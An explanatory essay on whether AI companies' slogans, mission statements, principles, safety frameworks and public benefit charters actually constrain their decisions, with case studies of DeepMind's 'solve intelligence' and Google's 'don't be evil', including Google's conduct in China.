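# Do mission statements constrain AI companies? "Solving intelligence", "don't be evil" and the evidence on corporate self-governance

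## What do companies promise, and when does a promise constrain them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish many statements of their intentions, some only a few words long. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set out to "solve intelligence", and Google told its staff "don't be evil". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises AI that benefits all of humanity. Other statements run to dozens of pages and list the tests a new model must pass before customers can use it.

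Laws on the most capable AI systems are recent and cover only part of what AI companies do. Many decisions about risky research, such as whether to train a more powerful model or when to release one, therefore depend on self-governance, meaning rules that a company writes, applies and can change itself. Supporters see companies' published statements as a real check on their conduct, while critics see them as advertising. Judging who is right in a particular case requires some vocabulary and a way to tell whether the statements affected what the company did.

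### Seven kinds of statement

The vaguest kind of company statement is the slogan, a memorable phrase that stands for a firm's values without defining them. An early version of Google's code of conduct introduced "Don't be evil" as the company's "informal corporate motto". Founders or early employees coin such slogans, and managers can drop them when they like. Nobody can prove that Google breached its motto, because nobody has settled what counts as evil. Google printed the phrase in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but it had no legal force even there, as Ortutay (2026) pointed out for the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

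A mission statement is a firm's short public account of what it exists to do. The founders or the chief executive usually set it, and they can replace it. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg announced a new mission for Facebook, to "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together", as Fortune (2017) reported. The company, now called Meta, has since adopted another. A firm that strays from its mission statement may disappoint staff and customers, but the statement alone carries no penalty.

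A code of conduct is a formal document that sets out how a firm's staff should behave, often as part of their terms of employment. Google's current code covers all employees and board members, and a breach can lead to discipline or dismissal. Google writes and revises the code itself, and in an early edition it told staff that the core principles "won't change, but the specifics might". The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, must approve any waiver of Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* for a director or executive officer. This arrangement works tolerably well against an engineer who takes a bribe, but much less well when the chief executive and the board make the doubtful decision, because they also enforce the code.

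AI principles are a published list, written by senior management, of what a firm will and will not do with AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the company's latest list, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which names five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Adaptability covers changes to the principles themselves. Altman expects that OpenAI may at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and he promises to be open about "when, how, and why" the principles change. Euronews (2026) found differences between the new list and OpenAI's 2018 charter. Someone who thinks the company has broken a principle can complain in public, but usually nothing further happens.

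A voluntary commitment is a narrower, specific promise that a company makes to a government or the public without being legally required to. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that evaluate advanced models. OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles rather than a legal charter, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for the promise.

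An outsider can picture what breaking that promise would look like, which is hard to do with "benefits all of humanity". But OpenAI still has considerable discretion, because it judges whether the rival is value-aligned and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment loses credibility with whoever received it and may provoke legislation, but it ordinarily owes no fine.

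Safety frameworks are more detailed. Each is a lab's written policy tying specified dangerous capabilities of its models to specified safeguards or limits. For example, a framework might require the lab to meet a certain security standard before releasing a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples of such policies. The lab's own specialists draft the framework, and its leadership approves it and can amend it, sometimes shortly before a limit would have applied. Legislators have begun to take an interest in this area, and OpenAI supports state measures in California, New York and Illinois that combine public reporting on catastrophic risks with "enforceable accountability" for developers.

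The last kind of promise is a contract or charter clause, which gives someone outside management legal rights. Both sides must agree to change a contract, and either can sue over a breach. A corporate charter is a company's founding legal document, which the board and stockholders can amend together. Several AI companies have used their charters to become public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with US regulators to sell shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit.

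Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the point of such a clause to Ortutay. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, turning him down would have breached their duty to stockholders, because his offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant for that situation, because it gives directors a lawful reason to weigh something besides the price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) accordingly rated Anthropic's legal duty as more significant than Google's old motto.

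Companies can change or drop their charter commitments, though. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, compared Anthropic's successive documents and found that the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 version and for "long term benefit" in later ones. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to Quartz.

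Anthropic has tried to back its clause by giving trustees with no financial stake in the company power over its board. According to its S-1, these trustees, who make up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elect and remove a majority of the board, while the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

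A more specific promise is not necessarily more binding. Anthropic's charter purpose is about as broad as any mission statement, yet its directors have a legal duty to weigh it. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is far more specific but has much less legal backing.

### What the companies currently say they are for

The companies' own publications give the current wording of their promises. Google's is in Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025. OpenAI's is on its *About* page, Anthropic's is in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, and that of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is in *Understand the Universe*. Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-up Safe Superintelligence give theirs on their websites.

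| Company | Current wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | "to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful" | Mission |
| Google DeepMind | "build the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly" | Self-description, without the label "mission" |
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Mission |
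| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Purpose as a public benefit corporation |
| Meta | "Build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible" | Mission |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | "Understand the Universe"; also "build AI tools that assist researchers in solving complex challenges" | Headline; mission |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Mission |

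Three of these missions don't mention danger. A Google executive could release or cancel a hazardous model without contradicting the company's mission to organize information, and the same is true at Meta and xAI. The other four contain a word like "safe", "responsible" or "benefits", so an employee who opposes a release at least has something to quote. Safe Superintelligence has the narrowest wording, so if it started selling an ordinary chatbot, anyone could see that it had abandoned its mission. But that wording doesn't help someone who wants to slow down, because the company also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

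xAI's entry has two parts because its wording has drifted. An older page, xAI's *Our Mission*, gave "Understand the Universe" as the mission itself. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the phrase now stands above a more modest sentence about tools for researchers. The grander ambition has moved up to the parent: SpaceX's own filing for a stock market listing includes the aim "to understand the true nature of the universe", as Fortune (2026) reported.

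### When a statement constrains

A statement constrains a firm when the firm would have decided otherwise without it. Acting consistently with the statement therefore does not show that it constrained the firm. A bakery that would bake good bread anyway is not constrained by a mission to do so, even though it fulfils that mission.

Anthropic makes a strong claim when it calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". If that is true, the company should have made some decisions that went against revenue or convenience because of the mission, and outsiders should be able to see some of them.

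Nobody can rerun history without the statement. Four checks on the record come closest:

1. The text came before the decision.
2. The text ruled out the option in question.
3. The firm gave something up by following the text.
4. Law, an accident, publicity or staff pressure would not have produced the same decision alone.

The timing check guards against explanations written after the fact. In the principles of April 2026, Altman attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity. OpenAI had been buying computing power on a large scale well before then, so the published principle cannot have caused the earlier deals, though the belief itself may have.

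Broad statements tend not to rule anything out. Alphabet describes its approach to AI as "both bold and responsible", which could fit either a fast release or a slow one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expresses concern about a race that leaves no time for safety precautions, but also states that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A manager in a hurry could cite the charter as easily as a cautious one. The charter might even push the company towards a risk it would otherwise have avoided, which would also count as an effect of the text.

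Cost matters because following a principle is easy when it is profitable. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that costs the same to make whether or not it is true. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the "real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". But the cost has to come from the decision in question. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and that the founders intend to give away 80% of their wealth. These large commitments may be strong evidence of the founders' sincerity, but they do not show that the company ever turned down a profitable release.

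The check on other causes is the strictest of the four. Under it, a mission statement gets no credit for a decision if some other pressure would have been enough to produce it, even if everyone who made the decision sincerely had the mission in mind. This will sometimes be unfair to the company, but without the check, mission statements would get credit for every decision that a regulator or a broken data center would have forced anyway.

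The checks probably miss some real effects too. A mission may make an option so unacceptable that nobody proposes it, which leaves no refusal on record. It may also attract employees who would never have proposed it. Published internal papers, however, may overstate a mission's effect, because companies choose which ones to release and have an obvious interest in releasing those that show them acting on principle.

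### An invented case: the one-month delay

Suppose a lab has the mission "to build safe AI for everyone" and plans to release a model on 1 March. On 20 February its testers find that the model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network. The chief executive moves the release to 1 April and tells the press that the mission comes first.

The announcement is weak evidence. A lab that was simply short of chips would have every reason to issue the same one.

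The minutes of the release meeting would be much stronger evidence. Suppose they show that the head of sales wanted to release the model on 1 March with a warning label, and that a $40 million contract depended on the date. The chief executive refused, saying that the lab had for years taken "safe" to exclude any model with this ability. Engineers spent March building a filter, and testers repeated the attack before the release. Suppose also that no law required a delay, no journalist had heard about the test, and no employee had threatened to leave. Then we can credit the mission statement with the delay. The weakest part of this inference is the meaning of "safe". If the staff settled on that reading only at the meeting, the text had ruled nothing out beforehand, and the delay was due to the chief executive's judgement.

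Other facts would suggest that something besides the mission statement delayed the release. If the lab also had a safety framework that barred the release of any model with this hacking ability until a filter had passed a test, then the framework stopped the release, and the mission statement was at most the reason someone wrote the framework. A state law might have required the lab to report the finding and wait thirty days. The chips needed to serve customers might have arrived only on 28 March, in which case the lab could not have released the model earlier whatever it believed. If a newspaper had called on 21 February to ask about hospitals, fear of bad coverage might have been enough to delay the release. The engineers' work during the month helps to distinguish these explanations. If they worked on speed and price and left the hacking problem alone, safety was not the reason for the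 delay.

The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from the effect of the mission statement, because employees who protest often quote it. Suppose two hundred engineers sign a letter against the March release, and the company delays it. If they would have refused to help people attack hospitals under any mission, their refusal explains the delay. The mission statement is part of the explanation if they joined the lab because of its mission and won the argument by holding the chief executive to it.

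A promise can also constrain a company partly. The lab might have waited two weeks for a quick repair even without its mission statement, in which case the statement would account for the other two weeks of the delay.

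## What does "solving intelligence" mean, and what does it leave out?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In a Stanford talk (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis recalled their pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said that the investors were confused but that the founders really meant it.

DeepMind's founders used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI and, ideally, learning what intelligence is along the way. Hassabis used "everything else" to mean the big open questions of science. So the phrase began as a research plan to build a general problem-solver and then apply it to physics and medicine.

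### How the wording changed

The press picked up the phrase in the mid-2010s. In 2015 IBTimes UK reported a speech in which Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme. He also said the mission fitted Google's own, because AI turns unstructured information into knowledge that people can act on. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, cites a February 2016 Observer profile for the two-step version.

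The second half of the phrase varied. One version ended "use it to make the world a better place", according to razcle, a blogger who was a teaching assistant on a DeepMind-led course at University College London. Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind*, a repost of the company's own text, has "to advance science and benefit humanity" instead.

The first half later changed too. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". In its entry for a 2020 conference, DeepMind hoped for "solutions to thousands of problems", a narrower aim than solving everything, and called safety and ethics "the highest priority".

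The table of current wordings above gives Google DeepMind's self-description, but the company also states a mission elsewhere on its site, in *Finding humour in AI*: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Unlike "solving intelligence", which set out what researchers should work on first, this wording is about how to work and for whom, and almost any AI company could adopt it. Hassabis still likes the original phrase. He repeated it in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), and at Stanford he said that DeepMind might go back to it.

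### How far the framing holds outside DeepMind

AI research as a whole is only partly an attempt to solve intelligence, though people sometimes describe it that way. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls AGI and human-level AI one of the dominant ways to imagine AI's future, but stresses that people mean different things by these terms. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have missions of this kind, while Google and Meta do not.

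The ambition also goes in and out of fashion. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, received her doctorate in 1990, during a slump in AI funding. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she recalls being advised at the time to keep the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Many machine-learning researchers of the period presented their work as a discipline separate from AI.

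For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main sections sentence by sentence and marked every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (roughly, coping with new data) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no social need that the work might serve, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

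These figures cover only papers that the team chose because they were famous, and the newest is from 2019. The readers agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, but they agreed well on the overall ranking. Still, the gaps are so large that a stricter count would probably look similar. Most of these papers set out to improve a method, and "solving intelligence" describes the ambition of a few laboratories better than the field's daily work.

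### Is intelligence one thing?

"Solving intelligence" implies that intelligence is one thing, that it is a problem with a solution, that the solution would carry over to other problems, and that solving intelligence should therefore come first. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one thing to solve. They point out that psychologists and neuroscientists have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is. Mitchell finds that almost all AI research assumes intelligence can exist apart from a body, and she objects to that assumption.

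Legg and Hutter (2007) published *Universal Intelligence* three years before Legg co-founded DeepMind. The paper notes that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that their results are stable and predict academic performance. It then proposes a definition that would also cover machines, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

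To turn this into a number, they describe an agent as anything that chooses actions, and an environment as anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In a coin-guessing game, the action is the guess, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is the money won. The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there, and the definition includes only environments where the total reward cannot exceed 1.

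An overall measure has to combine these scores. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight that depends on its complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so every additional bit halves it. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its weighted scores:

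Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(environment)) × score(agent, environment)

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, an answer that would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

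A toy case with only two environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (K = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Complex (K = 3) | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.475 | 0.425 |

Agent A gets 0.45 from the simple environment and 0.025 from the complex one, a total of 0.475. Agent B gets 0.3 and 0.125, a total of 0.425. A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B has a much higher unweighted average (0.8 against 0.55) and performs perfectly in the complex environment. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and nothing else, gets a very low score.

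A small change in program length can reverse this ranking, though. If the program for the complex environment were one bit shorter, its weight would be 0.25, and B would win by 0.55 to 0.5. Program length depends partly on the programming language or, strictly speaking, on the abstract computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable choice, but in this toy case one bit is enough to change which agent wins.

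*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, nobody can work out any agent's true score, because no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg, by then at DeepMind, and Veness tried to build a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They argued that without a more precise definition, researchers would lack "reliable techniques for measuring progress".

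The formula shows that someone can define intelligence as a single quantity, but not that the abilities people call intelligent have a single cause that a laboratory could discover. The word "solve" suggests something closer to discovering such a cause.

### Whose goals the measure counts

Suppose the simple environment in the toy case rewards an agent for talking pensioners out of their savings, and the complex one rewards it for finding tumours on scans. Agent A is then very good at swindling pensioners and bad at finding tumours, but it still has the higher total. If the simple environment instead rewarded protecting the pensioners, and the complexity and scores stayed the same, neither agent's total would change.

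Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence leaves the goal implicit in the environment, which determines when rewards arrive. The measure includes nothing about who chose the rewards or who is harmed when an agent pursues them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it as an example of "Presuming Value-Neutrality", which means treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical choices.

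This criticism seems a little unfair to the mathematics, since a measure of intelligence isn't meant to settle how intelligence should be used. But a company's mission is supposed to guide its choices, and "solve intelligence" leaves whoever controls the finished machine to decide which problems it will work on, for whose benefit and at whose risk.

### Would anyone know when it was solved?

Researchers do not agree on what would count as solving intelligence. *Levels of AGI* (2023) compares nine prominent definitions of AGI before proposing its own two-dimensional scale. Definitions can also shift with commercial interests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

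Mitchell's history of AI gives another reason for caution. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. Researchers have repeatedly treated success on one task as a first step towards general intelligence. One critic she quotes compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. She also cites a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. A lab that calls its project "solving intelligence" runs a similar risk of mistaking each benchmark it beats for progress towards general intelligence.

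Some of Mitchell's evidence is out of date. In 2021 she counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but current models do it fluently.

Hassabis does specify an endpoint. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a fellow Google executive, he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, since the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. He suggests training a system only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He also wants to see a system propose a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers. He thinks proposing one is much harder than solving a difficult problem.

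By the time of the interview, AI was already good at solving mathematics problems. Deep Think, one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. But Hassabis thought the systems of the time still could not come up with a worthwhile conjecture of their own. He also saw them as inconsistent, because a model that solved Olympiad problems could still get elementary mathematics wrong when the question was worded slightly differently.

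People wrote the Olympiad problems, so the result does not meet Hassabis's harder test, but it is good evidence that "solve intelligence" was more than a slogan for investors.

### Would the solution carry over?

Hassabis's favourite evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, far too many to check. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes were plausible, and could then predict a new one within seconds. DeepMind then predicted some 200 million structures and published them for free. According to Hassabis, three million researchers now use AlphaFold. He calls protein folding a "root node" problem, meaning that solving it opens new branches of research. His work on it earned him a share of a Nobel Prize.

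AlphaFold, however, fits the two-step plan poorly. At Stanford, Hassabis himself called it a "specialized hybrid system", one that borrows ideas from general systems but works only on proteins. DeepMind achieved part of step two before it had solved intelligence.

The Olympiad result is somewhat better evidence of transfer because it came from a Gemini model, and Hassabis told Fortune that Google also builds Gemini models into everyday products such as Search and YouTube. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximize. Mathematicians, and increasingly computers, can check whether a proof is correct.

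Many other problems lack that clear objective. Governments disagree about how to share the gains from automation largely because people want different things, and better search does not help much when people dispute what counts as the best answer. Hassabis more or less accepts this. He told the Stanford audience that even if the technology succeeds, hard questions will remain about economics and then about purpose and meaning, and he asked economists and philosophers to work on them. He also concedes to Manyika that no practical system can be the best at every task. "Everything else" therefore means a large class of problems with checkable answers, and solving those would still be enormously valuable.

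### Should it come first?

Hassabis argues that there are too many big questions for one lifetime, so it makes sense to first build a tool that speeds up work on all of them. He adds that he would worry much more about disease and climate change if nothing like AI were on the way.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather see researchers pursue many specific goals and divide computing power more evenly among them. They suspect that money and fashion have made AGI the leading goal without enough scientific or social merit, a trap they call the "Goal Lottery". They admit that a better definition of AGI might fix this, but argue that people value AGI as a goal largely because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. For researchers who insist on a single goal anyway, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal has the right beneficiary, but it rules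 out about as little as AI companies' mission statements do.

Gebru and Torres go further, tracing the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that hosts the project. They also accuse AGI's promoters of using talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. Even if the historical argument is right, it cannot show whether a particular system is useful or dangerous today.

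Gebru and Torres's practical argument is stronger. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a machine meant for every purpose has no standard conditions of use. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

Hassabis partly shares this position. He said at Stanford that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, checking each step. AGI might have come ten years later, he said, but specialized systems like AlphaFold would have delivered cures in the meantime. He and his critics disagree about whether to build AGI at all, but both would have put better-defined, testable tools first. He blames the success of chatbots, and the commercial race that followed, for the path the industry took.

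### Has the phrase steered research or safety spending?

The best evidence that Legg and Hutter's work steered DeepMind's research comes from razcle, who wrote that it "guides the strategy at DeepMind". According to razcle, the lab built many environments of increasing complexity and measured how much reward a single agent could earn across them. DeepMind's early work fits this account. Its DQN program learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, which is very nearly an experimental version of the Legg-Hutter measure.

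But razcle did not work for DeepMind and said his account was his own reading of public information. Hassabis gives more ordinary reasons for starting with games: they are self-contained, an agent can practise safely, and the score is clear. The research also changed direction while the phrase stayed the same. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, and the combined lab concentrated on the Gemini language models. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google lacked the computing power for two such projects. The phrase fits both Atari agents and chatbots, so it cannot have had much influence on the choice between them.

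The sale to Google in 2014 looks more like a sacrifice for the mission, since Fortune reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. He says the mission mattered more to him than the money, and that Google's computing power would speed it up. This is good evidence that he believed in the goal, but weaker evidence that the phrase constrained anyone, because he says he would have found a way to pursue AI in a university if the company had failed.

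DeepMind had a dedicated safety research blog in 2019, when Hassabis's statement of the mission had no word like "responsibly". The newer wording has not protected the lab from competition. At Stanford, Hassabis described AI labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer to make a product safer gives an advantage to one that does not.

A proper test would compare DeepMind's spending on safety before and after its mission wording changed, ideally alongside a lab that kept its mission the same. Those figures do not seem to be public. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) does not provide this evidence either, since it leaves the relation between stated values and funding to future work.

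The phrase may have had more effect on who wanted to work in the field. Razcle found it inspiring and thought DeepMind's clear vision had drawn many people to these problems. If so, it probably attracted people eager to build AGI and gave them no particular reason to slow down.

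## Did "don't be evil" change what Google did?

"Don't be evil" is a prohibition, so it should have a better chance of stopping something than a goal like "solve intelligence". Google has also had the phrase for about 25 years, long enough to compare it with some of the company's hard decisions.

### Where the phrase came from

Most accounts credit Paul Buchheit, Google's 23rd employee and the creator of Gmail, with the motto. In *Paul Buchheit*, a chapter of her book on start-up founders, Livingston (2007) dates his suggestion to a meeting on company values in 2000. Other accounts give 2001, or name another engineer, Amit Patel. Buchheit said he wanted something that would be hard to take out once it was in. He also meant it as a jab at competitors he thought exploited their users.

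Colleagues soon tried to remove "don't be evil". The journalist Steven Levy describes the argument in his 2011 book about Google, which Casnocha (2013) excerpts in *Book Review*. Stacy Sullivan, who worked in human resources, suggested "Do the right thing" or something more positive, and two other early employees agreed, but Buchheit and Patel refused. Sullivan recalled that the engineers cared a great deal about not turning into Microsoft.

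The phrase became public when Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, mentioned it to a Wired reporter. Cindy McCaffrey, who ran communications, would have preferred to keep it a "silent code" among the staff. She felt Google lost control of it at that moment.

### What the founders said it meant

Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave the phrase a more definite meaning in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, included in the 2004 share prospectus. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that a company that does good things for the world will serve its shareholders better in the long run, "even if we forgo some short term gains". They also promised unbiased search results. Google would not accept payment for its results, for including a site or for updating it more often, and it would label advertisements clearly, as a well-run newspaper does.

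The promise about search results is probably the most testable meaning anyone at Google gave the slogan, since an outsider could catch the company selling a place in its rankings. But Google had other reasons to keep the promise, so keeping it would be weak evidence that the slogan changed what the company did. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, pointed out in 2009 that the law required search engines to separate paid links from results. Selling results would also have been bad business. When Playboy (2004) asked whether shareholders might push for it, Page replied that people use Google because they trust it.

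The promise to forgo short-term gains is harder to test, but the founders did keep enough voting power to honor it. They told investors that they and Schmidt would hold 37.6% of the votes after the share sale, and that executives and directors together would hold 61.4%. This let the founders turn down profitable business without fearing a shareholder revolt, but it also left new shareholders with little power to hold the founders to their principles.

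Outside search, what counted as "evil" depended largely on who was deciding. Playboy's interviewer reminded the founders of Schmidt's remark that evil is whatever Brin decides is evil. Page said it was not one of Schmidt's best quotes, but Brin gave a similar example himself. Google accepted advertisements for wine but not for hard liquor, a choice he called "just a personal preference".

### Google moved the slogan but did not delete it

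In an early code of conduct, Google said that staff usually connected the motto with how they served users, and asked them to apply the company's values to everything they did at work. In a later edition, Google said the motto also meant "following the law, acting honorably and treating each other with respect". This made the motto broader but less demanding, because almost every employer asks for those things.

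In 2015 Google reorganized under a parent company, Alphabet, whose code used "Do the right thing", the phrase Sullivan had suggested earlier. Google's code kept "don't be evil", although some outlets ran headlines saying the motto was gone.

In late April or early May 2018, Google cut "don't be evil" and its explanation from the preface of its code of conduct, and news reports spread that the company had deleted its motto. Search Engine Journal corrected them that May, noting that the word "evil" had gone from four appearances to one, in the last line. The mistake persisted in a 2021 NPR story, WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*, whose reporter found the phrase in the code and wondered when Google had put it back.

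The current edition of Google's code of conduct, last updated on 17 January 2024, still ends with an instruction to staff not to be evil and to speak up about anything they think "isn't right". But the 2018 edit made a substantive change. Google used to describe the code as a way to put "Don't be evil" into practice, and it now refers to "Google's values" instead. The code no longer explains what evil would be. Google made the edit while employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, though the timing alone does not show that the protest caused it.

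### Search in China

Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* describes "don't be evil" as the company's "moral compass" in hard choices, and whether to run a censored search engine in China was among the hardest. In 2004 Brin told Playboy that Google had never agreed to conditions set by the Chinese government, and that he was not happy with the portals that had. When asked whether he would rather compromise the results or be unavailable to millions of Chinese people, he did not choose, but said that the "don't be evil" policy sometimes led to "many discussions about what exactly is evil".

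In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, a search engine with censored results. Andrew McLaughlin, one of its policy lawyers, said publicly that filtering compromised the company's mission, but that offering no search to a fifth of the world's population compromised it more. Google also said it would watch conditions in China and reconsider if it could not achieve its aims there. Schmidt said that the company had used an "evil scale" and decided that staying out was the greater evil.

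In the 2011 talk *In the Plex*, Levy called this calculation a "moral spreadsheet" (Levy and Myers, 2011). Censorship was the big negative. On the positive side, executives expected more information to make Chinese users want more freedom. Google would also tell users when it had removed something, which might lead them to push back against their government.

The slogan came years before Google decided to enter China, but it didn't prevent that decision. Executives consulted it and concluded that they could go ahead. It may have encouraged the notices about missing results, but these followed an existing habit. Brin had described similar notices in 2004, after a copyright complaint from the Church of Scientology. China was also the biggest and fastest-growing internet market, which is enough to explain why a search company would want to enter it.

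Google's withdrawal from China in 2010 is better evidence that the slogan mattered. Before then, according to Levy, China sometimes blocked Google and sent its traffic to Baidu, the main local competitor. Officials also asked Google to censor Chinese-language searches worldwide, so that someone in New York who looked up Tiananmen Square in Chinese would find happy tourists and no protests. Google refused, and a group of executives secretly began planning a retreat. Then, at the end of 2009, hackers stole some of Google's intellectual property and got into the Gmail accounts of Chinese dissidents. Levy thought the Chinese government had almost certainly employed or supported the hackers.

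In January 2010 David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, announced that the company would stop censoring its results. He cited the attack, the surveillance it had exposed and China's growing limits on free speech online. Google soon moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong.

Withdrawing from China hurt Google, although its position there was already deteriorating. The attack, the new demands and the unfair competition may not fully explain the decision. Drummond said that the hackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies, and Microsoft kept running a censored search engine in China. Brin, whose family had emigrated from the Soviet Union when he was a child, was probably much of the reason Google acted differently. The publisher's summary of Levy's *In the Plex* mentions that Brin had disagreed with colleagues over China, and Levy told an audience that Brin led the discussions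 that ended in withdrawal.

Moral conviction very likely affected the decision, but that does not mean the slogan did. Google had censored results for four years under the same slogan before the facts changed. The 2006 promise to reconsider fits the withdrawal more closely than the slogan does, because it at least described when Google should think again. Even Buchheit could not say which choice his phrase favoured. In an interview with Kuria (2017), *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*, he offered the entry into China as a debatable example of a mistake, then pointed out that Google was now unavailable there and asked which was the greater evil.

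Google nearly made the same choice again. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that the company had been building Dragonfly, a censored search app for China, since 2017. Sundar Pichai, by then the chief executive, defended the work that October on much the same grounds as in 2006. He cited the mission of serving everyone and said the app could answer over 99% of queries. In December he told Congress that Google had no plans to launch search in China. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

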